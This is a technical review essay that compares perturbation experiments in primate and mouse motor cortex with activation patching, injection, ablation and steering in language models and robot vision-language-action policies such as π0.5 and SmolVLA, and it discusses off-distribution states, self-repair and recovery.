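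The distortion lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. In most of the datasets, the network fitted to ordinary trials predicted how the distortion would develop over the next 200 milliseconds. A circuit held to a set path should have returned to that path quickly, so these results favour the subspace-structured hypothesis.

The correlation does not prove that contraction changed the reaches. The researchers varied the current between sessions, partly to get an effect on behaviour, and a stronger current could both contract the states and separately alter the reaches by driving axons that run directly to the spinal cord. But if strength were the whole explanation, the overall shift might be expected to predict the change in movement too. The comparison of light with current also involves different monkeys. Still, the contraction fits Griffin and colleagues' earlier finding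 that strong current replaces a monkey's own muscle activity. If the cortex ends up in the same state for every reach, it can no longer send a different command for each one.

Full injection in π0.5 is an extreme case of contraction. Injecting the same recording into episodes with different scenes makes the activity at the injected positions identical in all of them, so the contraction factor across scenes is 0. This factor is a more useful warning than the size of the change because it measures how much information about the current scene the intervention has erased.

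### States inside the natural range

Activity kept within its usual dimensions can still be unnatural. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from sleeping mice to find the patterns that the primary visual cortex produces without movement or visual input. When the mice were awake, activity related to running was concentrated in these patterns.

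The researchers then converted recorded running speeds into light signals and used them to stimulate the motor or somatosensory cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Neither area projects directly to the visual cortex they were recording from, so the signals had to arrive indirectly. The resulting activity was again concentrated in the natural patterns, and it shared dimensions with the activity of real running. But a decoder trained on the light-driven activity could not recover the speed of real running. The comparison with running rests on only six sessions, but it shows that a dimension-by-dimension check is too weak, because artificially driven activity can share dimensions with natural activity without carrying the same content.

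### Patching through a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an artificial state can also make a language model produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The paper studied subspace patching, which copies only one direction of a component's activity from another run. Copying that direction can change the answer as expected even if the model does not store the relevant information there.

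Suppose a component of a policy outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when the instruction names the cup and −1 when it names the plate, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a positive value would make the policy choose the cup. Neither number normally determines the choice. Makelov and colleagues call the first a disconnected direction and the second a dormant one.

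Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, from the cup run into the plate run. The rule is

patched = h_plate + (v · h_cup − v · h_plate) · v

The cup run has the activity (1, 0) and the plate run (−1, 0), so their projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The difference is √2, and the patched activity is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The dormant value has gone from 0 to 1, which makes the policy choose the cup. But the two runs differed along v because of the disconnected value. Copying the whole component would have given (1, 0) and left the choice unchanged, so the component doesn't encode the choice.

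Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in language models on two tasks: identifying which person in a sentence receives something, and recalling facts. They also found a direction that faithfully carried information in the first task, so they do not reject subspace patching altogether. They consider it less prone to the illusion in the residual stream than inside a feed-forward network, where many directions have no effect on the output.

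Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The algebra shows that a direction like v can change an answer through a dormant path. The disagreement is over what to call an illusion and how often it occurs in a trained model.

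### Harmless and harmful divergence

Two years later, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of editing activations in language models. They found that all three produced patterns further from normal activity than normal samples were from each other. (Bryce Grant, who led the injection experiments on VLAs, is a different researcher.)

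Even simple edits can put a system in a state it does not produce by itself. Suppose the states it does produce fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are among them, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

Such divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. For example, a layer whose output depends only on whether a value is positive will treat 3 and 30 alike, even if 30 never occurs naturally. Divergence is harmful, which the paper calls "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave silent. Activating such a pathway is no problem for someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

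Satchel Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show the harmful case. It has three units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. In natural class A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third is always silent. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each of the two class B inputs, and the circuit then assigns both to class A. For one input, the first unit becomes active, as it does in natural examples of A. For the other, only the third unit does. A success rate would count both equally, even though the second relies on a hidden pathway that natural class A inputs never use.

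They suggest projecting an edited state back onto the range of natural class A states as a safeguard. In the second case, this removes the hidden activity, and the circuit no longer outputs class A. But the projected state lies exactly halfway between the two natural class A inputs, and the circuit does not classify that midpoint as class A either. A mixture of natural states is therefore not always a working state, which is also a reason to be careful with averages in ablation.

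A test can also miss the effect of a hidden pathway. An extended version of the circuit classifies the edited input as class A in one context, but in another context as a third class that would not have appeared without the edit. An edit to a robot policy may therefore work in one arrangement of objects and do something different in another.

### Whether distance reveals a wrong mechanism

Satchel Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activity. On one language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but they caution that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from natural activity can at least identify the bad cases.

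Researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway needed an input slightly stronger than any that occurred on the test prompts, so it had no effect in normal use. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer reverted. They then measured how well various scores identified the successes that had depended on a planted pathway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every such success ranked above every genuine one.

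On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state scored 0.21 to 0.46. The measure was misleading because successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activity than genuine successes. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activity normally varies in each direction, scored from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model, the task and the kind of pathway.

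A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held every later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the activity onto nearby natural patterns helped in only some models.

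These experiments show that distance can fail, but they used planted pathways, so they cannot show how often real models have the problem. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the researchers excluded the directions the model was known to use and searched for another. The risk is probably greatest when an algorithm searches for any edit that produces the desired answer, because the search does not favor natural routes.

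### How far injected activity lies from normal in π0.5

Bryce Grant and colleagues acknowledge that activation injection creates off-distribution states, and they measured how far these lie from normal activity. For a vector h, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the mean of the natural activity and Σ its covariance. If one value normally varies by 10 and another, independent of it, by 1, a deviation of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same deviation in the second gives 10. Ordinary activity in a large network scores well above 1, because small deviations in many directions add up.

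They fitted this measure to activity from six of the ten tasks that share one scene, with 8,000 samples per layer. They then scored new natural samples and the activity recorded on the other four tasks to be injected. The table gives mean distances in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert and the share of injected samples whose distance is below the 95th percentile for natural samples.

| Layer and reference activity | Natural samples | Injected samples | Injected samples in normal range |
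|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, six tasks | 18.0 | 46.9 | 0.4% |
| Last layer, six tasks | 16.7 | 34.4 | 6.5% |
| Second-to-last layer, source tasks added | 20.0 | 32.9 | 9.1% |
| Last layer, source tasks added | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.9% |

The injected activity came from the policy's own successful runs on tasks that the reference left out. Much of the large distance in the first row therefore reflects differences between tasks rather than a highly abnormal state, which is why the distance shrinks when the reference includes the source tasks. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a single Gaussian describes ten separate tasks poorly.

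The policy does not normally produce this late-layer activity together with this scene. The distance cannot detect such a mismatch because it is computed from only one layer. A better measure would take a pair of patterns, one from the action expert and one from the VLM pathway, and compare it with the pairs that occur in ordinary episodes.

Bryce Grant and colleagues also argue that distance from natural activity does not explain the override. They say their random vectors, which left the override rate at chance, were "at least as far" from natural activity as the recordings. But they report no distance for the random vectors, so readers can't check that comparison.

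The statement is probably true. Natural activity usually varies much more in some directions than in others, while a random vector spreads its length evenly. In the example with two values, a deviation of (10, 0) has a distance of 1, while one of the same length along the diagonal, (7.1, 7.1), has a distance of about 7. The random vectors may therefore have been much further from normal than the recordings, which makes them an imperfect control. They show that an abnormal state is not enough to produce the source behaviour, but abnormality may still matter, since an override could require both the recorded content and a state that the policy can't correct.

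One could separate these possibilities by injecting recordings from many source tasks and checking whether the override rate rises with their distance. This would reveal little with π0.5, because its override rate is already close to the maximum.

For these two layers, the playback derivation settles the question more directly, because it shows that there is no later computation in which an abnormal state could activate a hidden pathway or make the policy drift into a familiar movement. The researchers are right that distance doesn't explain the override, but the reason is specific to injection at the very end of the network. Their argument doesn't show that the same holds for injections in earlier layers, where many later components would process the mismatch.

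Liu and Chen's downstream test would be useful for checking, for example, the edit to π0.5's instruction tokens in layer 2, which usually restored the chosen task. If the edit still restored the task when later neurons were kept within their normal range for that task, a hidden pathway would be a less likely explanation.

### Steering towards a natural distribution

Another approach is to choose interventions that resemble activity the policy already produces. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) did this in the action experts of π0.5 and SmolVLA to change how fast the arm moves or how far it travels vertically. To slow the arm, they collected activity from fast and slow movements, leaving out those in between. They then used optimal transport, which pairs points from two distributions to minimize the total squared distance between paired points.

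When the robot is running, a classifier checks whether the current activity belongs to a fast movement. If so, the method finds the most similar fast example, P(h), looks up its slow counterpart, T(P(h)), and moves part of the way there:

h ← (1 − α) · h + α · T(P(h))

Adding a fixed vector to the activity would be simpler, but it moves every point by the same amount and so preserves the shape of the distribution. In SmolVLA, Khayatan and colleagues found that fast and slow activity had different shapes. A linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly in the later denoising steps, but its direction was a poor one for changing the activity, because no shift along it made one distribution match the other.

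In simulation, the transport method could raise or lower speed in both policies, usually with little loss of success. On a suite of long tasks, slowing the arm reduced success from 96% to 90%. The simpler methods were unreliable and sometimes moved a feature in the same direction whether the researchers tried to raise it or lower it. However, the comparison partly confounds the method with where it was applied, because the researchers applied the average-difference shift only in the VLM pathway and their own method in the action expert. The regression-based shift is a fairer comparison because they tested it in both.

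The name "distribution matching" also overstates what the method does in practice. The default setting, α = 0.5, produces the midpoint between the current activity and a slow example, which need not belong to either distribution. Setting α = 1 replaces the current activity with the slow example. This should bring the result closer to natural slow activity, but it reduced success further, likely because the example came from another moment, when the arm and objects were elsewhere, so using it alone discards information about the present scene.

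Some failures occurred because the intervention suppressed movement the task required, not because of abnormal activity. When the researchers reduced vertical movement on the suite with varied objects, the intervention worked as intended, but the gripper stayed too low to lift the object into the basket.

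## Recovery during and after a perturbation

An intervention that leaves behaviour unchanged may have hit an irrelevant site, or the system may have recovered before anyone measured the effect. Zebra finches need a day or two to recover from the loss of Nif, but cortical activity can recover from a pulse of light in a fraction of a second, and a robot policy can start correcting an error as soon as it receives new images. Timing helps distinguish the two explanations. Disturbing an irrelevant site should have no effect at any point in a trial, but if the system recovers, a disturbance that leaves too little time for recovery should change behaviour.

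### Disturbing a plan just before a reach

Churchland and Shenoy (2007), in *Delay of movement caused by disruption of cortical preparatory activity*, microstimulated monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex at different times during a delayed-response task, using currents too weak to move the arm. Stimulation around the go signal made the monkeys start their reach later, but stimulation earlier in the delay period had only a weak effect. The researchers attribute the later start to the time the monkey needs to rebuild its prepared plan after the current disrupts it.

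If rebuilding takes R milliseconds and the current ends g milliseconds before the go signal, the reach should start late by

max(0, R − g)

If recovery takes 80 milliseconds, a current that ends 200 milliseconds before the go signal does not delay the reach, while one that ends 30 milliseconds before it delays the reach by 50 milliseconds. A researcher who stimulated only early in the trial would have seen no delay and wrongly concluded that premotor cortex plays no part in preparing a reach.

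The current hardly delayed eye movements, so it did not simply distract the monkeys. Stimulating nearby primary motor cortex had little effect on when the reach began, even at currents slightly above the level needed to move the arm.

A delay is only indirect evidence that the brain rebuilds a movement plan after a perturbation. In people, a single electrical or magnetic pulse to the brain after a go tone can delay a movement by up to 150 milliseconds, and the muscles then contract in their usual pattern. This could also happen if the plan survived intact and the pulse only postponed its release.

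Even if the monkeys did rebuild something, it may not have been the same state. The Zuckerman Institute's *Movement Preparation* describes the hypothesis that the right movement can follow only from the correct preparatory state. *Neural dynamics of reaching following incorrect or absent motor preparation* (2014) compared ordinary delayed reaches with reaches made without a delay and with trials on which the target moved after the monkey had prepared. In the last two cases, neural activity bypassed the state in which monkeys normally hold a plan, although the first response to the target was similar. After a perturbation, a monkey may therefore reach without first restoring the plan it was holding.

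The model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* explains why this could work. In the model, preparatory activity settles quickly along the directions that affect the later movement and varies freely along the others. A disturbance confined to those other directions doesn't affect the movement, so it needs no correction. O'Shea and colleagues' light pulses may have caused a disturbance of this kind.

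The timing of a perturbation can also help separate the stages of an action. Schluter, Rushworth and colleagues delayed people's choices between movements with magnetic pulses over premotor cortex as early as 100 milliseconds after the cue. In a related experiment, pulses were effective at 140 milliseconds over the front of premotor cortex, 180 over the back, and 220 or later over sensorimotor cortex. This order fits a progression from choosing a movement to executing it. But when people already knew which movement to make and were waiting for the go signal, pulses over the front site and over sensorimotor cortex slowed them by similar amounts. Once a plan is in place, the time at which a pulse causes a delay is much weaker evidence of which stage a site belongs to.

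### Restoring a plan from the other hemisphere

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded from the premotor cortex of mice that were planning a movement and silenced much of it with light. The activity that specifies the coming movement quickly returned after they silenced it in one hemisphere, but not after they silenced it in both.

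The researchers also cut the fibres joining the hemispheres and found that each side could maintain preparatory activity on its own. Each hemisphere therefore seems to hold its own copy of the plan, and an intact copy can restore a damaged one.

The recordings show that the disturbed hemisphere regained its plan, which goes further than ordinary redundancy. Behavior alone could not have shown this, because the mouse would also have behaved normally if the intact hemisphere had controlled the movement by itself while the disturbed side stayed without a plan.

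In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues asked what kind of dynamics maintains such a plan in the same part of mouse cortex. Almani and colleagues describe three possibilities. Activity could stay wherever a disturbance leaves it along a line of stable states (a continuous attractor), or it could settle into one of a few separate stable states (discrete attractors). In the third, an outside input could move those separate states during the delay and carry the activity along.

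Inagaki and colleagues used light to disturb a mouse's neural activity during the delay. The activity usually returned to the pattern for the original choice, but sometimes it switched to the pattern for the other choice, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. This is good evidence for discrete attractors. Almani and colleagues favour the version with an outside input, because the activity quickly returned to its earlier level.

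A one-dimensional model shows how both outcomes can follow from the same rule:

dx/dt = x − x³

Let x = 1 stand for a planned lick to the left and x = −1 for one to the right. If a pulse moves x from 1 to 0.5, x gets back to 0.9 in about 1.3 units of time. Recovery takes about 2.3 units if the pulse moves x to 0.2, and if it moves x to −0.2, x goes to −1 instead. Recovery is therefore slowest just short of the point where the choice changes. On a continuous attractor, x would stay at 0.2 after a pulse moved it there.

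Averaging over trials can hide switches. If x returns to 1 on 80% of trials and switches to −1 on the rest, the average is 0.6, which looks like a partial recovery on every trial. Researchers need to examine single trials and compare those that switched with those on which the animal made an error.

### Continuous input and faster recovery

In 2025 Cong Zheng, He Cui and colleagues tested how recovery depends on incoming sensory information. They stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys that were waiting to reach for a target. The stimulation delayed reaches to a stationary target but not reaches to intercept a moving one, and neural activity recovered faster when the target moved. In their network model, continuous input about the target corrected the errors the stimulation caused.

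The same kind of stimulation in the same area thus delayed reaches to stationary targets but not to moving ones. A monkey can finish planning a reach to a stationary target early and then has to hold the plan, but it has to keep updating its plan for a moving target, and each update can replace what the stimulation disrupted. The difference therefore doesn't show that motor cortex matters only for stationary targets.

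Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, give outside input an even larger role. They built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and found that input from outside motor cortex produced its changes of state during a reach. If they are right, some apparent self-correction in motor cortex is the normal input arriving again. This evidence comes from fitted networks, though, and blocking the real inputs would be a stronger test. Input also can't correct every disturbance immediately, since the distortions O'Shea and colleagues caused with electric current lasted hundreds of milliseconds.

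### Repair within one pass

A robot policy can recover from a perturbation within a single pass through the network, over the denoising steps, or after the arm has moved and new images arrive. If the perturbation doesn't change the success rate, recovery at any of these stages could be the reason.

Recovery within a single pass is called self-repair. It happens when later components make up for one that a researcher has ablated. Measuring it requires two quantities. The direct effect is what the component itself contributes to the output through the residual stream, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is how far the output falls when the researcher ablates the component and lets later layers respond. Then

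self-repair = direct effect − total effect

For example, an attention head might add 3 units to a policy's preference for the cup over the plate. If ablating the head lowers the preference by only 1 unit, later components have made up the other 2, so self-repair is 2. If the preference falls by 4, self-repair is −1, because later components depended on the head and added to the drop.

Researchers first studied this kind of recovery in language models. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers that normally weakened the leading answer also weakened it less after the ablation. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models after ablating single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes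 overshot.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the network reads it. If the remaining components contribute 4 units to a stream of length 10, their normalised contribution is 0.4. If ablating a head shortens the stream to 8, their normalised contribution rises to 0.5. The network's preference partly recovers even though the remaining components add the same amount to the stream as before, so self-repair does not imply that the network contains a backup.

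Later experiments on robot policies have found many ablations with no measured effect, but they have mostly measured task success. Grant and colleagues ablated single features found by their sparse autoencoders. Task success did not change in 28% of concept-task combinations in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. The team suggests that the policies spread each concept over several redundant features. Self-repair or corrections based on later images would also produce this result.

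The ablation results suggest that π0.5 may correct errors after they occur. In most layers of its action expert, at least 40% of the ablations cut success by 50 percentage points or more. Few fell between these and the 54% that had no effect. A policy that corrects small errors completely but can't recover from large ones should produce this pattern. However, success rates based on few rollouts would exaggerate it.

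To measure self-repair in π0.5, a researcher could use the expert's output v, the direction in which it refines the actions. The direct effect of a component is its contribution to v through the final readout, with the normalisation held fixed. The total effect is the actual change in v when that component is perturbed. Both measurements need the same image, instruction and half-finished actions, so the researcher would have to make them within one denoising step.

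### Repair during the denoising steps

An error that survives one pass can still disappear before the robot moves. If the scene allows only one action, a*, a well-trained expert at stage τ should output

v = (a* − A) / (1 − τ)

where A is the half-finished action. In the earlier example, the right command was 0.8 and the value had reached 0.2 after five of the ten steps. Suppose an intervention now moves it to 1.2. The direction becomes −0.8, so each remaining step subtracts 0.08, and the command still ends at 0.8. The push leaves no trace in the robot's movement, even though the expert had to respond to it.

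When two actions are possible, the outcome depends on when the push arrives. Let 1 be a reach for the cup and −1 a reach for the plate, with both equally common in the demonstrations. If the starting noise follows a standard normal distribution, the average demonstrated action, given A and τ, is

m = tanh(τA / (1 − τ)²)

A perfectly trained expert outputs (m − A)/(1 − τ). It starts from noise of 0.3 and reaches the cup in ten steps. The table shows what happens when a researcher subtracts 0.3 at different times.

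| Time of the push | Value before | Value after | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 0.21 | −0.09 | −1, plate |
| After 8 steps | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1, cup |
| After all 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70, an inaccurate reach for the cup |

The push halfway through the steps changes which object the robot picks up. By the eighth step, the expert's choice is settled enough that it undoes the same push, but it can't correct a push made after the last step. This closely resembles the mouse experiments, because in both cases the activity either returns to the original choice or switches to the other one. An experimenter who intervened only at the eighth step would wrongly conclude that the expert doesn't influence which object the robot picks up.

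A real expert has learned the average only approximately, and it may respond badly to half-finished actions unlike those in its training data. The number of steps also varies between models, and GR00T N1.5 takes only four. OpenVLA-OFT produces its commands in one pass, so it can't recover in this way. Injecting at every step, as in the main experiments on π0.5, also prevents this kind of recovery.

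### Recovery through the robot's surroundings

Once the arm has moved, the policy can recover only by responding to the altered scene. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by starting policies in the middle of a task that had already gone wrong. They collected situations in which a robot had, for example, lost its grip or knocked an object out of place. They then replayed the actions that led to each situation and let each policy continue with the original instruction.

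All six policies tested on LIBERO succeeded in at least 85% of ordinary trials, but the best recovery rate was 64.4%, for π0.5. UnifoLM had the highest ordinary success rate, 98.83%, but its recovery rate was 48.00%. How well a policy completes a task from the beginning therefore poorly predicts how well it recovers.

These rates don't show how often policies recover from errors in general, because the researchers kept only situations from which four reference policies, including π0.5 and UnifoLM, had recovered in 10 to 90% of attempts. This removed the easiest and hardest cases. The comparison between policies is more useful than the absolute rates, though it too may depend on which policies served as the reference.

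Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. On a second simulated benchmark, one policy recovered in 86.36% of attempts when the hand was badly placed while approaching an object, and in 21.74% when the error came while the hand was placing the object. Starting π0.5 30 steps before the chosen recovery point raised its success on LIBERO from 64.4% to 74.0%. An injection that does no lasting harm early in a reach may therefore make the task fail if it comes later, even if it changes the commands by the same amount.

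Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, studied OpenVLA-OFT's recovery from a misleading visual disturbance. They removed the disturbance at different times and let the policy continue with normal images. Two comparison conditions added action errors of the same size without the misleading images. The direction of the error changed at random from chunk to chunk in one condition and stayed the same throughout an episode in the other. The table gives the share of long tasks that the policy still completed.

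| Chunks since the disturbance first affected the actions | Misleading images | Random errors | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After five chunks, or two seconds, the policy given misleading images had reached situations it could seldom recover from, while equally large errors of the other kinds did much less harm. OpenVLA-OFT keeps no memory from one chunk to the next, so the lasting effect must come from the changed physical state. Neither comparison reproduces errors that depend on the scene at each moment, which may be why the misleading images did so much more harm.

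This matters for injection experiments because a random vector of equal length may be a fair control for the immediate effect but a poor one for what happens afterwards. Injecting recorded activity sends the arm to a particular place, perhaps with an object in its grip, while injecting random activity makes it move incoherently. One of these situations may be much harder for the policy to recover from than the other.

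### What remains after an injection ends

The main injection experiments reveal little about recovery because the injection usually lasted for the whole episode. Fewer than 5% of Grant and colleagues' cross-task episodes continued beyond the end of the recording. π0.5's few successes on the destination task may include recoveries after the injection ended, but the results do not show when those successes occurred.

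In the random-vector control for the longer version of the experiment, π0.5 completed the destination task in 30% of trials on the suite with ten goals and in none on the suite with varied objects. Random commands are unlikely to complete a task, so the policy probably finished it after the injection stopped. If so, it recovered more often after random activity than after recorded activity, as one would expect from the results of Wu, Guo and colleagues.

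After injection, the physical arm performed fragments of trained tasks. The policy probably produced these fragments by continuing whichever trained movement best fit the disturbed scene. π0.5 computes each action chunk afresh from the current observation and instruction, so no injected activation remains in the network once the next chunk begins without injection.

The commands can't respond to a failed grip during full injection, so when the arm failed to grip the soft toy, it probably turned to something else only after the recording ended. Those trials therefore show the injected movement followed by an attempted recovery.

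A policy with recurrent memory, which carries some of its internal activity from one call to the next or keeps a record of its past actions, could behave differently. Memory could help the policy recover by letting it resume a reach for the cup that it had begun before the injection. Memory could also preserve the disturbance. If a simple memory keeps 90% of its content at each call, about 35% of a push remains after ten calls. If the memory has discrete attractors, a brief push could change its content permanently.

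Grant and colleagues expect injected movements to have less influence on policies that rely more on the current scene between chunks and less on an earlier plan. They have not tested this, and it may hold only if the policy gives the new images more weight than its memory.

### Testing for recovery with brief injections

A brief injection leaves the policy time to recover, which makes it possible to follow the recovery. The experiment could use π0.5 in a simulated scene that contains a cup and a plate:

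1. Run the policy with the instruction to pick up the cup. Save the activations, the starting noise and the complete physical state at every call.
2. Repeat the run with the same noise, but inject activity from a reach for the plate during one call only. Do this in separate runs early in the reach, shortly before the grasp and while the arm is carrying the cup. In further runs, inject at a single denoising step.
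3. Compare each run with the undisturbed one, tracking the activations separately from the positions of the hand and objects.
4. Restore the physical state that the undisturbed run had reached at the next call, and let the policy continue from there.

The third step shows how far the disturbance gets before it disappears.

| Furthest point with a clear difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The injected site | Later layers ignore the content or compensate for it |
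| The output v at one denoising step | Later denoising steps correct the error |
| The finished chunk and the hand's path | The policy corrects the error using new images |
| The object the robot picks up | The policy does not recover during the rollout |

When perturbing a site doesn't change the action, comparing direct and total effects can help distinguish a signal the policy ignores from self-repair, in which later components compensate for the perturbation. The experimenter also needs to inject the perturbation at several times before concluding that the site is irrelevant, because the action expert may already have committed to an action.

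Differences in activations are harder to interpret once the hand has moved, because different images produce different activations even if nothing from the injection remains in the network. Restoring the physical state removes the difference in images. In a policy without memory, the restored run should then match the undisturbed run exactly. If it doesn't, the experiment has a fault, such as the robot still carrying out commands from the injected chunk.

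In a policy with memory, the restored run may differ because the memory is still altered by the injection. A further run can separate the effect of the memory from that of the scene by keeping the disturbed scene and giving the policy its memory from the undisturbed run. If the policy goes back to the cup, the memory was responsible for the lasting effect. If it still goes to the plate, the scene alone is enough to cause the error.

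Restoring a simulator exactly requires saving more than the positions of the objects. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that a standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out the gripper's internal command, the current observation, and some settings for the position and appearance of fixtures. Omitting the gripper's command could change the first resumed action by 0.148 on a normalised scale. They therefore saved these values too, and accepted a restored state only if the policy repeated its original actions exactly and finished at the same step.

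*RoboRecover* instead replays the earlier actions and accepts hand and object positions that differ by up to 2 millimetres. That may be close enough for many tasks, but an experimenter should check by replaying undisturbed runs. Grant and colleagues found that moving an object by about a centimetre was enough to make an injected grasp fail. With a physical arm, someone has to put the objects back by hand, so a small difference after a reset is weak evidence that the injection has a lasting effect.

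As another control, the experimenter can move the hand to where the injection would have taken it, without injecting anything, then restore the policy's memory if it has one and let the policy continue. If the robot then picks up the plate as often as it does after an injection, the hand's new position explains the lasting error. The experimenter can also switch the instruction to the plate for one call and then switch it back. The number of chunks the arm takes to return to the cup measures how quickly the policy recovers from an ordinary change of goal.

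## Deciding where a policy selects its actions

Grant and colleagues conclude that the VLM pathway selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement, at least in policies that separate the two. This is a natural conclusion because the instruction enters through the VLM pathway and the commands leave through the expert, but it is also the most ambitious of the five claims about a site.

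### Injecting each pathway separately

Grant and colleagues injected activity from another task into one SmolVLA pathway at a time, over 720 rollouts in all. Injecting into the action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting into the VLM pathway gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm stalled until time ran out. The robot never completed its own task in either case. SmolVLA's overall override rate of 52.1% is the average of these two figures and hides the large difference between them.

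The arm hardly reached at all when the VLM pathway received activity from another goal. The claim that this pathway selects the goal predicts nearly the opposite, a competent reach for the other goal.

The claim could still hold, because the two tasks often had different scenes, and a robot that has selected a wine bottle has nothing to reach for if there is no bottle on the table. But the VLM pathway also supplies the expert with processed images, so the injection may have cut the expert off from the scene. Disrupting the pathway would also cause a stall if it only relayed a choice made elsewhere.

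SmolVLA's other results make the wine-bottle explanation unlikely. The injection replaced only the feed-forward outputs, which had failed to restore a missing instruction, so it probably did not transfer the other task's goal. The low override rate is consistent with this. It is well below the 50% expected if the robot's behaviour had broken down, so the arm's movements still mostly resembled those of its own task.

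The result for SmolVLA's expert is more informative than the equivalent result for π0.5, because part of the live computation still reached SmolVLA's output, so exact playback was not guaranteed. But a site that only executes movements would also redirect the arm when it received another task's activity.

### Whether this is a double dissociation

To separate two functions, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one site impairs only the first function and damage to another site impairs only the second. This pattern rules out the explanation that one function is just easier to disrupt. In a policy, a double dissociation would mean that disrupting the VLM pathway produces skilled reaches for the wrong object, while disrupting the expert produces clumsy reaches for the right one. The SmolVLA injections produce neither of these failures, but two other kinds.

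Feature ablations in SmolVLA come a little closer to showing where the policy selects its actions. The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, when Grant and colleagues ablated features associated with particular concepts.

| Task suite | Features in the VLM pathway | Features in the action expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ten goals in one scene | −10.7 | −4.7 |
| Spatial tasks | −8.5 | −17.7 |
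| Varied objects | +6.4 | −3.9 |
| Long and mixed tasks | +5.9 | +0.8 |

The first two rows show the expected crossover. The suite where the instruction matters most is harmed more by changes to the VLM pathway, and the spatial suite is harmed more by changes to the expert. However, the VLM column rests on only 210 cases, and ablation improved success on two suites by about as much as it lowered it on another, so differences of this size could well be noise. The suites are also poor stand-ins for selection and execution, because every task needs both.

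Decoding adds less evidence than it seems to. In π0.5, a classifier identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the VLM pathway and 62.6% from the expert, which Grant and colleagues describe as a modest gap of 14 points. That gap is between the pathway's best layer and the expert's last layer. It is 10 points between their best layers and 6 between their last layers. In the first layer, accuracy is higher from the expert, at 64.0% against 56.4%.

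Their attempt to separate goal from movement inside the expert is also weak. They found the 20 of the last layer's 1,024 values that best distinguished goals and copied in only those values from another task. The robot still did its own task every time on three of five task pairs. They take this as evidence that the layer keeps goals apart from motor execution. But copying 15 values that encode the direction of movement had just as little effect. If changing the values that supposedly encode movement doesn't change how the robot moves, the intervention is probably too weak to show anything about goals.

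### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Better evidence comes from the edits that restored π0.5's task after Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words. They tried several kinds of edit across all five VLAs. Some replaced the activity at the instruction positions with its average under the true instruction. Others added the average difference in activity between the two prompts, either position by position or as one direction shared by all positions. The table shows the most successful edit for each policy.

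| Policy | Filler, no edit | Best edit | Random edit | Edit from another task | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

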